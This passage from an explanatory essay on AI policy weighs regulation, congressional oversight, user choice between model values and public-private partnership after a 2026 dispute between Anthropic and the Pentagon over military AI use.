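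Patel thinks the Pentagon dispute should make people more wary of AI regulation. Anthropic has written that the most advanced AI may eventually need regulation like that of nuclear energy or finance. Patel fears that the government would interpret phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" however it wanted. Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticised the president's tariffs. They could also ban a model trained to refuse unconstitutional orders by calling its own sense of right and wrong an autonomy risk. A regulator could then remove the kind of restriction that Hegseth failed to get Anthropic to drop.

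Supporters of regulation can answer that general rules from a legislature are safer than orders aimed at one firm. A general rule also binds the president's friends, who have reason to complain if it is unreasonable. Companies know what it requires before they act, and judges have a standard to apply.

But the laws that officials used against Anthropic in 2026 were also general, and how well they protected the company depended heavily on their wording. The designation under the law that required an adversary failed in court, while the one under the more broadly worded law has so far survived. A law written in the vague terms Patel lists would probably protect developers even less. A safer law would need narrow definitions, a duty to publish evidence, and a quick appeal to an independent court.

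The lack of an AI regulator did not protect Anthropic either. Officials used procurement and export laws. Congress wrote those laws for other purposes, so they contain little about when the government may block a model.

Ball would rely mainly on existing law and on lawsuits by people harmed by AI, and would add narrow new laws once specific problems appear. He thinks even clever people are usually wrong about which harms to expect. His approach would give officials fewer new powers to abuse, but it is a poor plan if the first serious harm is a catastrophe. Smith worries, for example, that an angry teenager could get an AI agent to design a deadly virus and order it from a laboratory.

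Patel accepts that some regulation is inevitable and that it could stop companies from cutting back on safety to keep up with competitors. But he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a government to take control of AI.

### Dividing the authority

Mounk called the choice between the state and private companies a dilemma without a very good answer. A president cannot do much with nuclear weapons to watch citizens or manipulate public opinion, but AI could be useful for both, as well as for war. Putting AI entirely under state control might therefore threaten freedom at home in a way that state control of nuclear weapons did not.

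Many writers would start by giving Congress a larger role. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, complained a week before Hegseth's deadline that the rules were coming from ad hoc haggling. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, also argued for congressional action. Lawfare later called the existing system "regulation by contract" and argued that procurement law was not designed to answer such questions. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public may see only extracts.

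O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) proposed that the executive branch should need congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would reverse the effect of "all lawful uses", because the government could not go ahead unless Congress acted. It would also be slow, and a Congress loyal to the president might approve whatever he asked for. Members of Congress have also proposed narrower rules, including the safeguards for civilians discussed in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

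Amodei's idea of competing model constitutions, which Patel likes, would divide authority differently, by letting users choose between developers' values. Patel thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to dictate those values. User choice suits matters that mainly affect the user, such as how blunt a model should be or which moral outlook it should bring to a personal problem. It works badly when the harm falls on someone else, because a criminal planning a cyberattack would pick whichever model was most willing to help. Users also have little choice if only one or two developers have good models.

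Patel therefore also wants laws that bind the government as much as private users. He hopes that a ban on government use of AI for mass surveillance, censorship and control will become as firm a norm as the one against using nuclear weapons in war, which has held since 1945.

The Strategist suggested new kinds of partnership between companies and the state, and Sam Altman has said the two may need to work together more closely. A partnership could give the public a say in how developers train their models and give officials the expertise they lack. But partners have reasons to overlook each other's abuses, and a developer that shares power with the government may be less willing to refuse its requests.

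Laws that bind both governments and developers would keep the two separate. A developer could refuse an illegal request by citing the statute instead of defending its own policy, and officials could punish a company only for breaking an existing rule. Someone would still have to check what happens on classified networks, which voters can't see and developers may see little of. Congress could give that job to judges or independent inspectors with security clearances. The judges on the secret court that approved the collection of phone records also had access to classified information, so whoever does the job would also need a way to tell the public how they interpret the law.
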